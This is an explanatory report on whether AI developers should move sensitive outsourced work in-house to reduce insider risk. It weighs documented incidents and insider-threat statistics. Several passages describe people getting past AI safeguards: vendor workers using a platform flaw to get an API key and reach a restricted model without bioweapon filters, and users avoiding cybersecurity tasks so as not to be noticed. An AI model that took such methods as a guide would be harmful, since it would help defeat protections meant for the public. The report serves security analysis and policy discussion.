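# Contractors, employees and insider risk at AI developers: should sensitive work be brought in-house?

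## Who does the work at an AI developer, and what is sensitive about it

Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, depend on many people they do not employ. A doctor may grade a chatbot's medical answers through an online hiring platform, and an office worker in Nairobi may label recordings for an outsourcing firm. Some of these people see unreleased models, users' private conversations or the instructions that shape how a model behaves.

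Some people want developers to give such work to their own full-time employees. They argue that people on short contracts feel less loyal to the company, and that the company has less hold over people it does not employ. Opponents reply that this would cost too much and take away flexibility that developers need. They also doubt that it would improve security much, since employees steal and leak too.

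### Forms of engagement

An employee is a person on the developer's own payroll, usually full-time and without an end date. Anyone else who works for the developer is an outsourced worker. News reports often call all outsourced workers contractors, but strictly a contractor is someone whom a company engages individually for a task or a period. The usual arrangements look like this:

| Form | Who pays the worker | Who supervises | Who can dismiss |
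|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independent contractor | The developer, against an invoice | Largely the worker, who owes a result | The developer, under the contract's terms |
| Agency temp | A staffing agency, which bills the developer | The developer | The agency; the developer can send the person back |
| Vendor's employee | The vendor, a company that sells the developer a service | The vendor's managers | The vendor; the developer can cancel the contract |
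| Platform freelancer | The platform, by the hour or by the task | The platform's project managers and software | The platform; the developer can close the project |

Workers under different arrangements can do the same task. Keri Lloyd, a human rights adviser quoted by Thomson Reuters, says that in-house employees, outsourcing firms' staff and platform freelancers all prepare data for AI.

The columns also overlap in practice. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman who trained Meta's AI systems from the Nairobi office of Sama, an outsourcing firm. Sama employed her and logged her attendance. Meta did not formally supervise the workers, but by her account its software tracked the rest of her shift, including bathroom breaks, and nearly all the work ran on its tools. In April 2026 Meta gave notice that it was ending the engagement, and Sama, as the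 formal employer, made more than 1,000 people redundant.

### The outsourced jobs

Data work is the largest and best documented of the outsourced jobs. It was once mostly labelling, such as marking the objects in a picture, and much of it still is. A newer kind draws on professional expertise. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI for a living, follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. She found work through Mercor, a platform that supplies experts to AI developers. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose AI she was training, and her managers referred only to "the client".

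Such lists, called rubrics, are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training pushes it towards those that score well. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician, Alice Chiao, who grades medical answers this way and rewrites those she finds misleading or unsafe. Her judgement becomes part of the model, as would that of an incompetent or dishonest grader unless a reviewer caught it.

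Other workers review real conversations between users and chatbots. On her next project, Katya rated such conversations on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She received the offer on a Sunday evening, with the introductory video call scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

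Model testing is a much smaller field. Developers bring in specialists to look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its launch in 2025. Some tests need a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safety filters and so refuses far fewer requests.

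Like other large companies, AI developers can also contract out customer support, IT help desks, security and cleaning. These jobs have little to do with AI, and debates about the AI workforce tend to overlook them, but they give workers access to accounts and buildings. Support agents open customers' accounts to fix problems. Help-desk technicians reset passwords and replace lost login devices, and a convincing impostor on the phone can trick them into giving away access to an employee's account. Guards and cleaners enter rooms when nobody else is there.

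### How much work goes outside

Developers disclose little about who does this work. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which firms supplied human labelling for their models. Her study, which the Dutch research centre SOMO published in March 2026, therefore relied on press reports, union statements and company publications. It found at least 30 intermediaries supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Almost 500 companies sell such services worldwide. The true number of suppliers to the five firms is probably higher than 30, and the count excludes contractors that do other work, such as answering telephones or guarding buildings.

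The firms vary in size and kind. Amazon advertises access to more than 500,000 independent contractors through Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has "more than five million experts" in its network. Mercor lists only about 400 employees. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

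The five million are a pool to draw from, and far fewer work at any one time. 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 people work through Mercor in a given week. By the company's own figures, it pays out $4 million a day at an average of more than $95 an hour, which makes at most 42,000 hours of work a day. Over a week, that is roughly the hours of 7,000 full-time employees, or about ten hours for each of the 30,000. Any plan to put these people on a payroll would need to account for how few hours most of them work.

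Several companies may stand between the worker and the developer. Katya answered an advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles. It passed her to Mercor, which put her to work for a customer she could not name. Arends describes contracts that run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. The pattern extends beyond poorer countries. CWA, an American trade union, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that they too worked for "complex webs of contractors".

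A vendor may also serve rival developers at once. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, a large data vendor, Google quickly moved to cut ties with the firm. Silva cites reports that Google feared Meta would gain insight into its strategy, priorities and data. That concern was about who owned the vendor, and would have applied even if all its workers were honest.

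### What there is to harm

The most discussed asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A thief who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control and retrain it to drop its safety measures. Later security fixes cannot recover the stolen copy.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, points out that they are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Some can be picked up in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen. A person may need only a good memory to steal an insight, whereas stealing a model's weights means getting a very large file out of a guarded system.

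Access to an unreleased model is valuable even to someone who doesn't copy it. Developers use their strongest models internally before the public sees them. For example, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues warn that an insider could use such a model for cyberattacks or weapons development, and a helpful-only version would rarely refuse.

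Insiders can leak training data and instructions or tamper with them. A leaked rubric shows competitors what a developer is trying to teach its next model. Tampering is less visible and possibly worse, since corrupted examples or grades could alter how the model behaves long after the person responsible has left. When user data (conversations, recordings and account details) is compromised, most of the harm falls on the users. Security systems, such as logins, monitoring tools and door badges, matter mainly because they protect everything else.

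The outsourced jobs reach these assets very unevenly. Arrangements differ from one company to the next, but the duties themselves suggest roughly this pattern:

| Outsourced job | What it ordinarily touches |
|---|---|
| Data labelling and expert feedback | Training data and instructions; sometimes the answers of an unreleased model |
| Review of user conversations | User data; the instructions for judging it |
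| Model testing | Unreleased models, at times without safety filters; some algorithmic insights and security details |
| Customer support | User data |
| IT help desk | Security systems, and through them whatever its callers can reach |
| Guarding and cleaning | Door badges and alarms; screens, papers and talk that may reveal algorithmic insights |

None of these jobs normally requires a copy of the weights. Most data workers, the largest group, have little prospect of getting access to them, but a help-desk technician on modest pay might be able to do so with one forged request. It therefore makes sense to call work sensitive if the access it gives would let one person cause serious harm, whatever the job title. By this definition, probing an unreleased model with its filters off is sensitive work, but captioning video clips is not.

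An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper on outside testing. The paper recommends non-disclosure agreements along with technical and physical safeguards, though these agreements do little to stop people from unknowingly sharing things they half-remember.

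### Insider risk

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, whether or not it employs them. Insider risk is the chance that such a person causes harm, multiplied by the damage their access allows.

The risk a worker poses is the chance that they cause harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a leak that costs $100,000, and that an engineer who can reach the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a theft that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 a year for the data worker and $100,000 for the engineer, even though the engineer is ten times less likely to do harm. Headcount also matters, since 5,000 such data workers together pose as much risk as five such engineers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field,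 highlights RAND's 2024 advice to reduce the number of people who can reach sensitive systems.

Some insiders cause harm deliberately, for money, out of grievance or conviction, or on behalf of a foreign state. Some of these malicious insiders take the job for that purpose, and the same agenda describes state-backed operatives who get hired for remote work under false pretences.

A careless insider can leak information without meaning any harm. OpenAI has presented its staff with a scenario in which a spy, at a playground with a child, makes small talk with an employee and keeps returning to the subject of work. The employee gives information away just by being friendly. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

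An insider may act under coercion. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) listed employees whose authoritarian home countries force them to spy as one danger, and a security consultant told Mint that spies may look for personal secrets to use as blackmail.

The argument from loyalty applies mainly to malicious insiders. A loyal employee can still talk too freely at a playground or give in to a threat against their family. Better training and closer supervision might reduce carelessness, and both may be easier to provide to employees, but that is separate from the loyalty argument and needs its own evidence.

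### Three versions of the proposal

People who want the work brought in-house want different things. The broadest version would convert everyone, where conversion means replacing an outsourced worker with an employee, who may be the same person. Developers would not have to judge which jobs are dangerous, but they would have to offer permanent posts to people hired for short projects. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor recruits astronomers, poets and dermatologists for projects that may run for weeks or months. Some end sooner, and Katya's first one stopped two days after she joined.

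A narrower version would bring only sensitive work in-house. That would keep the number of people to hire manageable, but someone would have to decide which work is sensitive, and going by job title would probably pick out the wrong people. Model testing is among the most sensitive outsourced jobs, but outside testers are valuable partly because they don't answer to the company whose model they test. Making them employees would close a security gap but take away that independence.

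The remaining version limits what each person can access and records what they do with that access, applying the same rules to employees and everyone else. Delaney and colleagues come close to this position. They treat "employees or contractors" as a single threat and want developers to tell regulators how many employees and how many contractors have each level of access. The weakness of this approach is that some people need dangerous access to do their jobs, so a developer still has to decide whom to trust with it.

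The risk of bringing work in-house depends largely on what employees can access. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that anybody at OpenAI with access to the code could see the technical details behind many of the company's projects. OpenAI has since moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work. At a company with controls that loose, a data worker who became an employee with access to the code could take far more than before.

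## Security incidents at AI developers, by contractors and by employees

At least ten security incidents at AI developers and their suppliers have become public in enough detail to ask whether it mattered who employed the people involved. Five came through outsourced workers or outside suppliers, and five came from the developer's own staff. The useful comparison is with what would have happened if the developer had employed the same people directly, given them the same task and access, and kept the work on its own systems. Some of them might have behaved differently because they would have had more to lose, and the developer might have rejected others before hiring them. In some cases, no vendor would have held the files that someone took.

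### Incidents through contractors and vendors

In April 2026 Anthropic let a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their software. It withheld the model from everyone else amid concerns that hackers could exploit it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used it regularly since.

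One of the unauthorized users of Anthropic's Mythos model worked for a third-party contractor of the company. The group combined this person's access with search techniques that security researchers commonly use, according to Bloomberg's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. They seem to have been hobbyists, since their Discord channel is devoted to hunting for information about unreleased models. Fortune (2026) added that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, another supplier.

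Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) says screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account, so there is little doubt that the group had the model. How the group used it is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they gave it simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them.

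Anthropic gave a fuller account that August in a report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a handful of people working for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model directly. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos for about two weeks, without the filters that should block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it in April from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. This was probably the same case as the Discord group, since the month, the vendor setting and the two weeks all fit, though The Next Web does not connect them.

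Direct employment would probably have prevented this incident. Anthropic had been running Mythos internally for weeks, so an employee who was merely curious may well have been able to use it with permission, and sharing it with strangers from a forum would have put a well-paid job at risk. A background check is less likely to have helped, because belonging to a Discord channel about AI models is not a crime and would not appear in any register. Fixing the platform flaw that the contractors needed was a much cheaper remedy, and Anthropic did so on the day it learned of the flaw.

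The August report also disclosed a wider lapse on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outsourced workers talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons filters did not run on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they had some 133 million exchanges with the models. Most could chat freely rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted these workers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* paraphrases the report as saying that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, such as a post in red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

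The cause was an Anthropic setting, meant for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the record of suspicious conversations, so nobody reviewed them. Anthropic later had another of its models review everything the workers had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms. Of the other 440, all but 62 were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming, and found a few ambiguous conversations but no clearly worrying misuse.

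The 757 are not evidence that employees were less honest than contractors, since testing the models' limits is presumably part of an employee's job. But the case for employment tends to treat weak checks and disabled filters as one problem, and the episode shows that they are separate. Hiring the 50,000 directly would have replaced the vendors' weak checks with Anthropic's own, but the filters would still have been off.

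Mercor lost its data to outsiders. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting applications to AI services. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* links that attack to a group called TeamPCP. A second group, Lapsus$, known for extortion, then claimed to have broken into Mercor and posted samples of what it said it had taken. These included data from Slack, an office messaging service, and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Tom's Hardware puts the allegedly stolen data at about four terabytes, including job candidates' profiles and personal information.

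Mercor confirmed the attack and called itself one of thousands of companies affected. It did not say whether anyone had taken or misused customer or contractor data, so accounts of the theft's size and contents rely largely on the thieves' claims. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a Meta spokesman confirmed in a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that the training methods of leading models were the most valuable thing exposed.

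The breach hurt the workers too. One class action covers more than 40,000 people. Another accuses Mercor of collecting background checks and other vetting data on applicants and sharing it with partners, and of monitoring contractors' computers and passing the results to clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If they are even partly right, the checks meant to show whether outsourced workers could be trusted also created another store of sensitive data that could be stolen. Mercor recovered quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation.

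No Mercor worker did anything wrong in this incident, so more loyal or better-vetted workers would have made no difference. Keeping the work off Mercor's computers would have helped. If Meta had hired the experts itself, anyone who stole data from Mercor would have found none of Meta's instructions. But Meta would then have had to guard those instructions and the experts' personal records, and it might also have used LiteLLM.

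In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a vendor to Meta, Google and xAI, managed much of its work for them in online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Meta had recently announced that it was buying a large stake in Scale. Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages across 85 of the documents. Some were marked confidential and described how clients were trying to improve their chatbots. Others listed contractors' names and private email addresses and noted who was suspected of cheating. The reporters found no sign that anyone had exploited the files. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

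Open links are convenient for a company with a large and changing workforce because it doesn't have to set up accounts for people who may leave within days. Employees get company accounts anyway, so a developer using its own staff would have had much less reason to leave the documents open. Converting contractors to employees might therefore well have prevented the exposure, although Scale was able to end it by changing a setting.

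Anthropic told customers that in January 2024 a contractor had accidentally sent a file with their names and outstanding credit balances to an outside party. It called this an isolated human error and said that nobody had breached its systems and that it knew of no malicious use. The contractor presumably needed such files to do the work, and an employee with the same task could have sent one to the wrong recipient just as easily. Software that checks outgoing files for customer data might have prevented the mistake in either case.

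Outsiders can also get in through a supplier when none of its workers is involved. In October 2026, AI agents sent by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They entered through third-party software, according to the news site eSecurity Planet. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the agents reached meeting notes, Slack messages, and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic says they could not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it closed the access the same day.

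Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, while Cathedral says that it followed research standards. Cathedral's agents had no authorised access, so this was an attack by outsiders. Anthropic would still have been open to it if it had employed all its contractors directly, unless it had also stopped buying other companies' software.

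### Incidents involving employees

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the supercomputing data centres where it trains and runs its AI models. According to the indictment, as summarised in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese technology company recruited him as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own AI company and told investors that it would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

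Ding remained a Google engineer all this time. He spent months in China while a colleague scanned his badge at the door of a Google building to make him appear to be at work. Google noticed only when he moved more files to a personal account while in China. An internal investigator questioned him in December 2023. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding said that the files were evidence of his own work and that he did not intend to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google learned about the investor presentation soon afterwards.

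In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They did not allege at that point that he had given either company specific data from Google, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024). They later added charges of economic espionage, which covers theft intended to benefit a foreign government. His case is by far the best established of the ten because a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

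Ding's case is also a problem for the argument that work should be brought in-house for security reasons. Google had chosen him itself, given him a permanent job and put its own managers above him, which is what converting contractors to employees is supposed to achieve. Even so, more than 18 months passed between his first upload and the investigator's questions. A contractor hired to write one component might have had access to fewer files, depending on how Google set up the contractor's account.

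OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in a San Francisco conference room on 30 September 2026. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Investigators think the device had been there for about two days. OpenAI used its own AI models to work out where it came from, dismissed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. He faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

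According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint says that Alfozan had no permission to enter the room or attend meetings there. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him near the room several times and, after the discovery, going in to look behind the television. Prosecutors also say he used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, and where its executives would be. Security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the bag also held his wallet and identification.

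The allegations have not been tested at trial. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in November that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is five years. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, and US officials have presented the case as a national security matter, but they have not shown that any government was involved, and his lawyer denies that one was. It is unclear what, if anything, the recorder captured for whoever planted it. OpenAI has seen no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

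If the allegations are true, Alfozan relied less on technical privileges than on ordinary ones, using a badge to enter the building and a search tool to find out who would meet where. Agency temps and vendor staff who work on site often have both, and a cleaner would have had a more plausible reason to be in the room. Being an employee did not stop him. It may have helped the investigators, who had footage and search records from OpenAI's own premises and systems, though they could have collected the same evidence about any worker there.

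NDTV reported that OpenAI staff had warned for years that too many colleagues could see the technical details of its projects. No known theft depended on this access, but it could let one disloyal person do a great deal of damage. The weakness applied to employees in particular, because the company had trusted them by default.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that one of its early engineers took its secrets on the way to a competitor. In a suit filed in August 2025 it accused him of copying confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, to a personal device after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. He had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares shortly before. By the company's account he admitted to taking files when its lawyers confronted him, and had tried to cover his tracks. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while the dispute continued.

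These are one side's claims in a civil case, and xAI has an interest in discouraging other engineers from leaving. The suit is still a useful illustration of how algorithmic insights ordinarily leave a company. The engineer had access to the files because he helped build the product. Companies grant shares partly to keep employees loyal, but his had become valuable enough for him to sell them and leave. Contractors can also leave for a rival, but few of them have this kind of material.

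ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's AI model. Rumours circulated in China that more than 8,000 processors had been damaged and tens of millions of dollars lost. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products were unaffected. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a rough indication of the loss it believed it could justify in court.

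Interns fall somewhere between contractors and employees. The developer selects and supervises them itself, but they have no permanent post and usually leave within months. Chinese press reports suggested that the intern was angry about how the team shared out its computing power. A permanent contract might have given him more reason to restrain himself, or just more time to act on his anger. The case is clearer evidence of the need to restrict access. A junior, temporary member of the team could apparently disrupt other people's training runs, and limiting who could alter shared code and jobs would have made that harder.

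Anthropic's largest known leaks of its own material were accidents. In late March 2026, a wrongly configured publishing tool left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Days later, the company accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in an update. The code ran to about half a million lines, and copies spread online within hours. Anthropic blamed human error for both leaks and said the second had exposed no customer data or credentials.

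The contractor's misdirected file two years earlier was also an honest mistake at the same company, and it exposed customers' names and balances. The later mistakes gave competitors a detailed look at an important product and at plans for a new model. People who prepare a software release have more to leak than people who handle billing, whatever kind of contract they work under.

### Why the public record is a biased sample

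Whether a case becomes public has little to do with how common or serious such cases are. Prosecutors and corporate lawyers pursue thefts of valuable secrets, and the people who hold those secrets are mostly employees. A data worker who copies a rubric is more likely to lose the project, and perhaps their account on the platform, which leaves no court record. Data protection laws require companies to report some leaks of personal information, but a company that loses only its training methods can often keep quiet.

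Google, OpenAI and xAI each discovered the suspected theft or bugging by their own engineers, whereas outsiders exposed most of the vendor cases. A tip alerted Anthropic to the misuse of Mythos, Lapsus$ advertised what it had stolen, and journalists found Scale's documents. Developers see much less of what happens at their vendors than of what happens in-house. Even on its own feedback platforms, Anthropic kept no record of suspicious conversations for eleven months. Contractors therefore probably do more harm than the public cases suggest, although each undetected instance may be small.

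On the other hand, a company may prefer to settle quietly with a senior engineer whose betrayal would alarm investors, while it can blame a vendor with less harm to its own reputation. Skilled spies, whether employees or contractors, may never appear in any list of incidents. Ding might not have appeared in one if he had not made one more transfer from China.

Anthropic appears in four of the ten cases, perhaps because it is the most forthcoming of the large developers rather than the least secure. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failed safeguards. With so few cases, one or two more disclosures from another company would change the comparison. The ten cases also leave out some well-documented risks of dishonesty among outsourced workers, such as the bribery of support agents at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

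For these reasons, the cases cannot show whether contractors or employees are more dangerous per person. They are better evidence of how incidents happen, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of incident is possible and what it would have taken to stop it.

### How many cases conversion would have prevented

Making the contractors employees would plausibly have prevented three of the ten incidents: the misuse of Mythos, the exposure of developers' files at Mercor, and Scale's open documents. The change in the worker's own employment status would have made the difference only in the Mythos case. In the other two, the benefit would have come from removing the vendor, which a developer could partly achieve by having the vendor's workers use the developer's systems. That arrangement can also fail, as the contractors who reached Mythos did so through a flaw in one like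 it.

Converting contractors to employees might have prevented three of the ten incidents. That figure somewhat understates the case for conversion, because conversion could not have prevented the incidents in which the person was already an employee. Of the five that came through contractors and vendors, it might have prevented three. But the employee cases are evidence against the idea that employing people makes them safe, and they include the most valuable thefts proved or alleged.

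Several incidents had more than one cause, so some appear twice below. The word "alleged" marks accusations that no court has upheld. No known misuse involved Anthropic's missing filters or OpenAI's widely readable code, and neither counts as a case.

| Cause | Cases | Conversion would plausibly have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty | Mythos misuse; Ding; Alfozan (alleged); xAI engineer (alleged); ByteDance intern (alleged) | 1 of 5: Mythos |
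| Error | Anthropic contractor's misdirected file; Anthropic's release of code and internal files | 0 of 2 |
| A vendor's weak security | Mercor; Scale AI; Cathedral's entry through third-party software | 2 of 3: Mercor (developers' files only) and Scale AI |
| Excess access | Mythos misuse; Alfozan (alleged); ByteDance intern (alleged) | 1 of 3: Mythos |
| All cases, each counted once | 10 | 3 |

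## Do contractors cause more insider incidents than employees? What the statistics show

Ten incidents are too few to compare contractors with employees, so it helps to look at larger collections of insider cases from outside the AI industry. Some cover the American armed forces and intelligence agencies, and others companies of all kinds. Several record who employed the insider.

Most of these statistics use "contractor" to mean more than a person hired individually for a task. In the US government figures below, the word covers anyone who works for the government through a private firm, as well as individual consultants.

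### Theft of American defence secrets

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a research unit of the US Department of Defense, has collected espionage cases since the 1980s. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) used public records to study 83 people who had deliberately removed the department's material without permission. All were arrested after 19 November 1985 and had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by the end of 2017.

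When they began, 44 of the 83 were in the armed forces, 18 were federal civil servants and 12 worked for federal contractors. The rest included retired people, employees of companies with no government contract, and four people whose jobs are unknown. Two people are counted twice because they had a second job alongside military service. Contractors made up about 14 per cent of the 83.

The conviction rule leaves out two of the best-known contractor cases. Edward Snowden has never stood trial, and Harold Martin's case was still open at the end of 2017. Prosecutors accused Martin of taking 50 terabytes of data from a government client over two decades, possibly the largest theft of classified material ever. Including both men would raise the contractor count only from 12 to 14 but greatly change any estimate of the damage.

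A longer series from the same centre does include people who never reached a courtroom. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences up to 2015. Some had fled, died or accepted immunity before a trial. Herbig groups them by when they started:

| Began spying | Armed forces | Civil servants | Contractors | Unrelated or unknown job | Total |
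|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 15 | 8 | 11 | 68 |
| 1980–1989 | 35 | 16 | 8 | 15 | 74 |
| 1990–2015 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 22 | 67 |

Contractors' share rose from 12 and 11 per cent in the two earlier groups to 21 per cent in the latest. Herbig thinks this probably reflects the government's hiring of many more contractors after the attacks of September 2001. The increase also amounts to only six people. The two collections overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Both include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency.

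Jaros and colleagues found signs that nine of the 83 had sought a particular job in order to steal. They found no such signs for the other 74, and concluded that the great majority turned against their organisation after joining it. *Personnel Security*, a leaflet from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes a similar pattern. It cites the Insider Data Collection Study, which NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, published in 2013, and refers to insider acts by "employees" who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties later changed.

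That wording is easy to misread as a finding about permanent staff. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security*, the authority's longer guidance, uses "employees" to cover permanent, temporary, seconded, contract and agency workers, so a statistic about "employees" in this sense can't show how contractors compare with permanent staff.

### Fraud, sabotage and theft at companies

CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a database of insider crimes against public and private American organisations. In *Spotlight On*, Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) searched it for crimes by "trusted business partners", meaning outside firms or individuals whom the victim had given authorised access. Contractors and temporary staff were responsible for 34 of more than 300 cases, roughly 10 per cent. Employees of firms that provided an outsourced service were responsible for another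 11.

Nine years later the proportion was higher. *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, reports that the insider was a trusted business partner in 20 per cent of cases and was not in 73 per cent, with the remaining 7 per cent unclear.

The mix of partners had also changed. In the 2010 partner cases, individually hired contractors, consultants and temps outnumbered the staff of outsourcing firms by three to one, but by 2019 outsourcing staff accounted for 59 per cent of partner cases. Outsourcing staff rose from about 4 per cent of all cases to about 12, while contractors, consultants and temps fell from roughly 10 per cent to 7. Companies may have outsourced more whole services in those years. The database may also have changed, since the institute warns that its categories shift over time. The slides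 give percentages but not the number of cases.

Both counts cover only malicious acts, so they would not include a contractor who carelessly sends a customer file to the wrong address, as happened at Anthropic. The 2019 figures come from publicly documented cases, most of which ended in a prosecution or a lawsuit.

The 2010 study is more informative about the kinds of crime outsourced workers commit. Among offenders who were non-technical staff of outsourcing firms, 88 per cent committed fraud. A typical offender processed insurance claims and learned which ones nobody checked. Among offenders who were technical workers engaged individually by the victim organisation, 74 per cent committed sabotage. Weiland and colleagues found no sabotage by outsourcing firms' staff, and suggest this is because they usually work off site and lack the necessary system privileges. If that is right, access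 explains much of the difference between the two groups, and it may also explain much of the difference between outsourced workers and employees.

### Breaches that involve a third party

The largest dataset in the field, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), is the least useful for this question, although people who worry about vendors often quote it. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. A third party played some part in 48 per cent of the breaches. That share was 30 per cent in the previous edition and 15 per cent in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

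"Involvement" here includes cases in which criminals reused stolen passwords on a supplier's system, so a breach can count even if no vendor's worker did anything wrong. The Mercor breach would presumably count as well. Privilege misuse, the abuse of legitimate access, accounted for only 3 per cent in the 2026 edition.

Even that 3 per cent does not separate contractors from employees, because Verizon's classification scheme counts both independent contractors and employees as "internal" actors and reserves "partner" for suppliers and other outside firms. The rise from 15 to 48 per cent is a good reason to check vendors' security, but it is not evidence about the honesty of their workers.

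### What security staff fear

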